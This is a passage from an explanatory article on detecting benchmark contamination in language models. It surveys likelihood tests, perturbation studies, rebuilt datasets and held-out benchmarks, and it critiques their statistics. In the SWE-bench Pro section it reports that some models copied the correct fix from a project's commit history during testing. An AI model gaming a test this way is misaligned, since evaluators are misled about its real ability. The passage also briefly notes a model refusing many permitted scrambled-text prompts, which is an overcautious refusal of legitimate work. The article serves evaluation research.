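That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, an unexposed model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The faults also increase the advantage of prior exposure. A model that can recall the original fix can supply the unmentioned function name, whereas one that solves the problem independently may fail. These hidden requirements work a little like the fictitious listings in Rural's telephone directory, although nobody planted them and a model can sometimes guess a function name.

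### What happened to the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. The company's probes had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Less than five months later, after another audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that post to July 8, 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 to be broken, while software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty.

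The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code. Because they retrieved the fix during the test, no search for memorized text would detect it. Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE. OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

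### Likelihood scores

Questioning a model about one task at a time is slow, and it reveals only what the model can be made to recite. Statistical tests look for weaker signs of exposure in the probabilities the model assigns to text. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually probable text may be one the model trained on, or it may just be simple.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) compares a benchmark's perplexity with that of two sets of similar text, one that the model had probably trained on and one too recent for that. For GPT-3 and early Llama models, the text of three reading-comprehension benchmarks had about the same perplexity as old Wikipedia articles. But Li tested only the passages, which came from Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show that the models had trained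 on the questions.

Min-K% Prob, a widely used method introduced by Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looks only at the words that surprise the model most. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable tokens, and training on the text makes them less improbable. The score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20. In a text of ten tokens, the score is then the average over the two least probable. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, it is about −3.9 (using natural logarithms). If training has raised them to 0.3 and 0.5, it is about −0.95.

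On Wikipedia articles, the method had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The 0.72 may overstate how well the method detects training data, because the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones described events from 2023 onward. A method that only detected recent topics would also have scored above 0.5. Liu and colleagues cite later research that found such differences between seen and unseen texts in existing tests.

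In Shi and colleagues' tests, training texts were easier to detect in larger models than in smaller ones. But detection became harder as the amount of training data grew and as each text appeared less often. This makes today's large models harder to test, because they train on trillions of tokens and may see most texts only once. More recently, Lan and colleagues applied a different likelihood method to Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, using questions from GSM8K and MATH that both models had definitely trained on. The four scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.73, all below the method's usual threshold of 0.85, so it missed every case. Rewording the questions lowered all four scores further.

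Later training can hide other signs of exposure. Some tests ask a model the same question many times, on the assumption that a memorized answer varies less than one the model works out. Lan and colleagues argue that these tests fail for models trained with reinforcement learning, because that training encourages varied lines of reasoning.

### Whether the model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents the only test here with a mathematical guarantee against false alarms. Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed, usually arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders.

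In the basic version, the tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme without exposure, is

p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled versions is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. Very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

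To check that the test works, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of up to about 1,000 questions each, including each set between one and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values close to zero, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of contamination.

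The guarantee depends on the order being arbitrary. If a benchmark runs from easy to hard or groups its questions by topic, even an unexposed model may assign a higher probability to the published order. The tester also has to allow for repeated testing, since a 5% threshold will produce on average one false alarm for every 20 clean benchmarks. A negative result is weak evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because the test can miss a file that appeared only once in the training data and is likely to miss questions that were shuffled, reworded or copied individually from forums.

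### Whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It measures the average log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of a benchmark item, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the added item usually helps by showing the benchmark's style and format. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the added item helps little and may disrupt the model's recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose average log-probability falls when another item is added.

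Zawalski and colleagues at Nvidia tried this method on 13 models with public training data. It distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to classify than single texts. The seen datasets also included scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, so differences in the type of text may explain some of the separation. Stronger support comes from fine-tuning experiments, in which training a model on a dataset raised its score above 90% each time.

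A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score also rose on MMLU questions they had left out. CoDeC therefore seems to detect familiarity with a benchmark's style, which helps in spotting shallow generalization but doesn't identify exposure to particular items. Unseen datasets mostly score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%. Adding unfamiliar labels such as "Question:" can also lower the score of a dataset the model has seen. The researchers suggest treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same benchmark. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested scored well below 80%.

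### Cutting off the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can often solve a problem whether or not it remembers the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has seen the problem before. The Zero-CoT Probe, which Lan and colleagues published in May 2026, removes this written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). For models with published weights, the tester begins the reply with words that introduce the final answer, and the model must give it immediately. For closed models, the tester can only instruct the model to give the answer alone.

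Some models can do a little arithmetic without writing anything down. The probe therefore compares the original questions with versions that have the same structure but new wording and numbers. These are the percentages that two models with seven billion weights answered correctly without reasoning:

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (exposed) | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
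| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (exposed) | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K (exposed) | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (exposed) | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (not exposed) | 16.0 | – | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (not exposed) | 23.5 | – | 22.0 |

The models did clearly better on the original numbers only where they had been exposed. On GSM1K, a set of similar problems published after both models had finished training, Qwen2.5-Math's lead of 1.5 points is small enough to be due to chance. On both GSM8K and MATH, most of the advantage on the original numbers remained after rewording, which makes the probe more useful than completion or likelihood tests for detecting reworded contamination. It may not work as well on the strongest closed models, because developers increasingly train them to reason step by step and they may not follow an instruction to skip the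 reasoning.

Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1:

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1)

If the odds before the test are even, a p-value of 0.01 gives a confidence of at most 0.89, because B is the strongest evidence for contamination that the p-value could represent. The figure is also presented as a measure of how severe the contamination is, which is doubtful because, with enough questions, even a tiny gap produces a very small p-value and a confidence close to 1.

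A high confidence also doesn't mean that the benchmark score is inflated. When Lan and colleagues let the models reason normally, they found no significant difference in scores between the original questions and those with new numbers. The models had memorized some of the answers but could apparently solve the questions without them. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on reworded test questions, and scores with normal reasoning rose significantly on the original questions but stayed stable on held-out ones. The probe gave a confidence close to 1 in both experiments.

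## Changing the questions and measuring the drop

The Zero-CoT Probe compares a model's answers to original and altered questions while suppressing its reasoning. Most testers make the same comparison with the reasoning left in. They make controlled changes, called perturbations, to a benchmark's questions and measure how far the score falls. This works on any model that answers questions, because it needs neither the training data nor token probabilities, but it is hard to work out what caused the fall.

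### What each change holds fixed

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a drop could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The problem and its answer | The model needed the original phrasing |
| Answer options (order, or the wrong options) | The question and the correct answer | The model remembered a letter, or a familiar set of options |
| Language | The problem and its answer | The model's recall works mainly in the original language |
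| Setting (names, places, story) | The numbers and the method | The model relied on a familiar story |
| Numbers | The method | The model remembered the answer, or steps that fit only the old numbers |
| Rule of the task | The form of the task | The model learned the usual procedure and can't adapt it |

Every row also has a possible explanation other than retrieval. For example, the new version may be harder, or the model may be weaker in the new language.

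*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that rewording a question and changing its meaning should affect recall in opposite ways. A model that relies on recall may fail when the wording changes, but may still give the old answer after a small change in meaning. Testers should therefore look at which wrong answers a model gives. When the baker question has new numbers, the right answer is 80. A careless solver might answer 320, the number sold, but has no reason to answer 45, which was correct for the original question. A model that answers 45 is probably recalling the original, much as a mistake shared by two works suggests copying.

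### Counting the items that change

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 questions in original and altered form. The model solves 55 of them only in the original form and 15 only in the altered form. On the other 430 it gets both versions right or both wrong. The drop is (55 − 15) / 500, or 8 points. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

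which gives √66.8 / 500, or about 1.6 points. The true drop is therefore probably between 5 and 11 points.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. From the two scores alone, 80% and 72%, the standard error of the drop would be about 2.7 points, because differences in difficulty between questions would add uncertainty. Pairing also reveals the 15 questions that the model got wrong in their original form but right after the change. Models change some answers for no interesting reason. If the tester writes many versions of each question, she should treat all versions of a question as one unit, since versions of a hard question all tend to be hard.

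The tester can allow for added difficulty by subtracting the drop of a reference model of similar strength that finished training before anyone wrote the originals. If that model drops by 5 points on the same pairs, only 3 of the 8 points need another explanation. With a standard error of 1.6 points on each drop, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3, so the remaining 3 points could easily be chance. The reference model also needs a high enough score on the originals for the added difficulty to show, since a model that scores 5% can't lose 8 points, however hard the new versions are.

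Human accuracy can also serve as the reference. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested three models, including GPT-4o, on questions about characters in well-known films, television shows and novels. Replacing the characters' names lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 45.2% but changed people's by at most 2.2 points, so the questions were still answerable. In a separate test, the models named the source of 94% to 98% of passages with the original names, but only 24% to 40% after the researchers substituted names from a different culture. The change therefore disrupted recall of the scripts. It may also have kept the models from using general knowledge of the characters, which a reader is allowed to use.

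### Tasks with changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), an early and influential experiment by Wu and colleagues, compared how models did on tasks under the usual rules and under changed rules that kept the form of the task. In base-nine addition, for example, the digits and layout look familiar, but 7 plus 5 is written 13. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the experiment used 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2.

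The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, though they mostly still did better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its drop.

That result supports a claim about transfer. A model that adds correctly in base ten but poorly in base nine has learned something narrower than addition in general. The drop is not evidence of contamination, because the model may never have seen the base-ten sums in the test, and people would probably make more mistakes in base nine too.

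### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test with changed numbers is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with gaps for names and numbers, filled each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In a second set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but should not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

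These are some of the scores in percent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, but changing the numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also concluded, much more broadly, that current models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Most of the debate since has been about that broader conclusion.

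### The dispute over the drops

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalyzed the published scores. They tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21 of them between scores on the original questions and scores on those with new names and numbers. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. When they took one model from each of seven families, they found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

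Two of the four significant results may come from a mistake in the original table. The table lists identical scores on the altered questions for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, and likewise for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, although each model's two versions scored differently on the original questions.

The nonsignificant results for the other 21 models are weak evidence that they didn't decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published results for each question, so a paired test was impossible. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a real drop of 5 or 6 points would often not be statistically significant.

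Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the new questions had harder numbers. The Apple paper's example template came from a question with 62 toys, but its new totals range from 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini on this template by 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's actual drop over all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was only 0.8 points.

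Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the disagreement is partly about what reasoning is. The critics assume that each answer has some chance of being correct, so scores naturally vary between sets of questions. The Apple team argues that a solver that understands a question will also solve it when the names change, so any variation beyond rare slips is a sign of something wrong. They accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They had also checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a typical question takes three calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by less than two points, but the score fell by about eight.

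For *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and kept the result for every question, which the first critics didn't have. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty to test whether the new versions lower a model's odds of answering correctly. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

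Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the eight worked examples that precede each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four alternative formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared only when the model could write code and have a computer do the calculations, which suggests that it was bad at arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, larger numbers did not fully account for the drop, and the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

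The drops in GSM-Symbolic were therefore real for some small models, but they were modest and partly due to arithmetic. They don't support a general claim that language models can't reason. All the rerun models have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

### When the old method no longer works

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can reuse a method, but not whether it has learned when the method applies. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 graduate-level annotators alter 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways, which they call simple and hard. Both kinds of change make equally small edits to the text and change the answer, but the original method still works only after the simple changes.

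In one of the problems, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must then be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right answer in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it replaced the new condition with the old one and answered 1/12.

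All 18 models did much worse after the hard changes. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original questions, 95.0% after simple changes and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4% on the same three sets. The drops can't be read as a measure of recall, because the annotators deliberately made the hard versions more difficult and Huang and colleagues report no human scores for comparison. They read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorized methods, but the sample is small and the attributions are a matter of judgment.

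The clearest sign of recall in their results comes from a much weaker model, MetaMath 13B, on the problems with simple changes. Some of the 279 problems come from MATH's public training set and the others from its test set. After simple changes, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. If simple changes made problems harder in general, the score should have fallen on both sets, although 5.2% leaves little room to fall.

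### Results from 2026

The largest test of new numbers on recent models is Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, in a version dated November 2026. They had GPT-5 turn each benchmark problem into a template, a program that fills the gaps with valid values and a program that computes the answer. The answer program had to produce the published answer when given the original values. Six experts with doctorates then solved 220 of the resulting competition problems themselves and accepted all of them. The 16 models tested include GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though none of the strongest models of late 2026. These are their average scores in percent:

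| Benchmark | Original problems | Original score | Score on new versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

Beyond-AIME serves as the reference. Its problems are at least as hard as AIME's, but fewer people have used or copied them. Since the same procedure barely changed its scores, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the drops on AIME come from familiarity with particular problems. The older AIME exam had been public for a year longer, and its drop was twice as large. The pattern held when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions. Familiarity also affected the rankings. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on the original 2024 problems to twelfth on the new versions.

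This is good evidence, but the published margin of error makes it look more precise than it is. The 95% interval for the AIME 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences between the 16 models but not the uncertainty from using only 30 problems. If a few new versions happened to be harder, every model would lose points on them, so the 16 drops are not independent evidence. If the change varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 30 problems would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. The 2024 drop would still be clearly different from zero, but the 2025 drop and the difference between the two years might not be. Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which would run the procedure on problems published after all the models had finished training.

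*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reports a new version of NoOp, the test that adds irrelevant clauses to questions, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause was that some three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which would change the score of the game. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy dropped by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

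GPT-4o is the most informative of the three, because the test used a version from the time of the Apple study. Progress since 2024 can't explain why its drop of about 32 points disappeared, so ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original effect. But the test had only 117 questions, and the filter may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. A second model doing the same check accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though there was also no significant drop on the clauses it accepted.

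Irrelevant information can still cause errors on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to graduate economics problems without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell, and the models rated the problems as easier.

The effect of scrambling the text depends on the model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the models how to undo each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. The worst-affected open model lost 54% of its accuracy on average.

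Models also have trouble when a text contradicts what they learned in training. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, the change in scores ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5.

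The gap has closed for new numbers in grade-school problems, and has nearly closed for added clauses when those clauses really are irrelevant. The best closed models can also handle scrambled text when they don't refuse the task. The gap remains for new versions of well-known competition problems and for documents with altered facts. These studies did not repeat the tests that changed a task's rules or the hard changes from MATH-Perturb, so they don't show whether recent models handle those better.

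### Whether an altered benchmark is a repaired one

Some researchers alter benchmarks in order to keep using them after contamination. For this to work, exposure to the old questions must not help with the new ones, and the new ones must measure what the old ones did. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 kinds of alteration against both requirements. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion weights that three detection methods had judged clean, and then trained them on the benchmarks themselves. Each alteration received two scores:

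- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and altered versions.
- Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

The scores compare results question by question because equal averages can hide differences on individual questions. Suppose a clean model solves the first two of five original questions and the last two of the five altered ones. Its accuracy is 40% on both sets, but only the third question has the same result, so fidelity is 0.2.

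These are some of the results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models. Light exposure means one pass through the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and heavy exposure means three passes through the benchmark alone:

| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance, light exposure | Resistance, heavy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
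| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that asks for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small changes to the questions preserved the meaning of the score but barely reduced the benefit of exposure, while larger ones reduced it more but changed what the benchmark measured. No alteration meant to preserve the meaning significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks. Reordering the answer options changed a clean model's result on almost one in five MMLU questions, so testers have to allow for that much noise.

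Some low fidelity came from plain mistakes. For example, "At what age can you vote?" became a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

Translation had one striking success, on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance under light exposure from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. The models had apparently learned the invented facts in a form they could use only in English. Fidelity may have been high only because clean models got most of the questions wrong in either language.

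Low resistance can have causes other than recall. On GSM8K, resistance was about 0.75 under light exposure whether or not the questions were altered. The models may have recalled the answers despite the new wording, or the extra training may have made them better at word problems. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs questions of the same kind left out of the training, as in the controlled-dose experiments covered in a later section. None of the 20 alterations just replaces a problem's numbers with new ones, so the study provides little evidence about methods like VeRA.

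### Drops without recall, and recall without drops

A model's score can drop even if it has memorized nothing. The toy problem in GSM-Symbolic had larger numbers, most of the new NoOp clauses were ambiguous, and the scrambled AIME problems came in a format that some models couldn't decode. Each of these differences lowers scores regardless of whether the model has seen the original questions.

The opposite error is easier to overlook because an unchanged score looks reassuring. Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model that recognizes the problem can still recall the answer. Lan and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-Math, which mostly kept its advantage on the original numbers after rewording. Similarly, a model that unscrambles an AIME problem recovers text it may have memorized, so GPT-5.4's resilience is evidence about how it handles format and doesn't show whether it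 had memorized the answers.

Altered questions can also turn out easier, which raises the new score and hides recall. Cheng and colleagues tried to make harder versions of AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, but the average score rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. One likely reason is that a program had to be able to compute every answer, which favors problems a model can solve by trying every case.

### Deciding what is incidental

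Testers can alter questions and measure a model's success rate at each level of generality. A copyright court can't do this, because it has one accused work and can't ask the defendant to write it again with a different plot. But testers still have to decide which parts of a question are incidental and which belong to the problem, and this raises the same difficulties as the courts' filtration step.

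The five small kiwis show how much can depend on that decision. The Apple researchers treated the clause as irrelevant, while *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that someone who bothers to mention unusually small fruit may want them left out of the count. An element can also be incidental in one task and essential in another. A baker's name doesn't affect how many rolls are left, but a character's name in a television script reminds viewers of everything they know about that person.

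Numbers are usually the safest thing to change in grade-school problems, but the writer of a competition problem often chose them with care. The AIME problem about number bases has two valid bases, and a solver who stops after finding one gets the wrong answer. Changing 97 to 87 leaves only one valid base, so stopping there no longer leads to a mistake. The original numbers are close to a case of merger, since few others would give the same problem.

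The majority in *SAS* left the final filtering to the party making the claim, and a similar rule would suit these tests. A tester who attributes a drop to recall should publish the altered questions and justify the changes, so that others can check them. Nobody could check GSM-NoOp this way, so the forum post had to rebuild the test from three published examples.

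## Writing new questions and keeping them private

An altered question is still based on one that the model may have trained on. Testers can avoid this with held-out items, which are missing from the training data because they are secret or too new. To get such items, testers can write new questions using an old benchmark's original method, collect questions written after the model finished training, keep questions private, or ask about events that haven't happened yet.

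### A rebuilt ImageNet

A rebuilt benchmark can show whether models generalize, but only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. The best-known attempt involved ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition models. The models didn't train on the test photographs, but researchers had spent almost ten years keeping whatever changes raised the score on them. The models might therefore have become good at those photographs in particular.

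In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original data collection procedure to make 10,000 new test images. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave online workers nearly the same labeling instructions. They also made 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

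new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop. Chance could explain only about a percentage point with 10,000 images. If years of tuning to the old photographs were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. The researchers therefore settled on the third cause, that the new photographs were slightly harder. They acknowledged that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison couldn't detect.

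Small decisions about which photographs to include turned out to matter a great deal. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labeled object. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the photographs | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement rates of the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
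| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row is puzzling because workers agreed on these photographs about as often as on the originals (71%), yet accuracy was almost 12 points lower. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to matching the photographs by agreement rate. Only about ten workers had rated each photograph, so the rates were noisy and some photographs could match by chance. The paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads each time and appear to match.

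Similarly, some confusing photographs from Flickr received high ratings by luck and entered the new test set. When 40 workers rated each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues left 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The same mistake can affect language benchmarks. If a tester draws new questions from a harder pool and keeps those that seem as easy as the old ones, some will have seemed easy only by luck.

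### A new version of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did for GSM8K what Recht's team had done for ImageNet. Their company, Scale AI, had people write new word problems without help from a language model, using three GSM8K problems as examples each time. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Reviewers discarded any that a second person answered differently, and the team then dropped more to keep the numerical answers about as large as those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 became GSM1K, which Lan and colleagues later used as unexposed material for their probe.

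The team checked in several ways whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but both models were weak at arithmetic, so their scores might not reveal a small difference in difficulty.

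Accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

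The leading models may have been strong enough to solve new problems without relying on what they had memorized from GSM8K, or their developers may have filtered the training data better. Zhang, Da and colleagues favor the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Their evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody outside Mistral could inspect the data.

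### Recent questions and secret questions

Rebuilding a benchmark takes a lot of work, and the new version goes out of date as well once its questions are public. Several projects therefore add new questions continually or never release them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it limits exposure |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Problems from programming contests | Records each problem's publication date, so a tester can select those newer than the model |
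| MathArena | Mathematics contests | Tests models soon after each contest and marks any model released later |
| SWE-rebench | Bug fixes in public software projects | Collects new tasks automatically and marks results on tasks older than the model |
| ARC-AGI | Puzzles made of colored grids | Publishes practice puzzles but keeps others hidden for scoring |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | Keeps most problems private, including about 50 whose solutions OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, does not have |

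A dated question can show generalization only if the model finished all its training before the question appeared. A developer's announced cutoff date may cover only pretraining, and later training can include newer material, so it is safer to use the model's release date, as MathArena and SWE-rebench do. The question must also be new in substance. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the thirty AIME problems from 2025 had similar versions online, although the exam itself was new.

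With dated questions, a tester can also look for a drop in a model's score at its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench found in 2024 that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the models' release, while OpenAI's models were fairly steady. But problems also vary in difficulty from month to month, so the tester should subtract the drop of an older model that trained on neither the earlier nor the later problems, as with altered questions.

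Dated questions don't stay new for long. A problem from 2025 is no longer held out for a model trained in 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of the testing firm Artificial Analysis' methods, now lists LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations. Replacing old questions keeps a test new but makes it harder to compare a new model with one tested two years ago on different questions.

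### How secret questions leak

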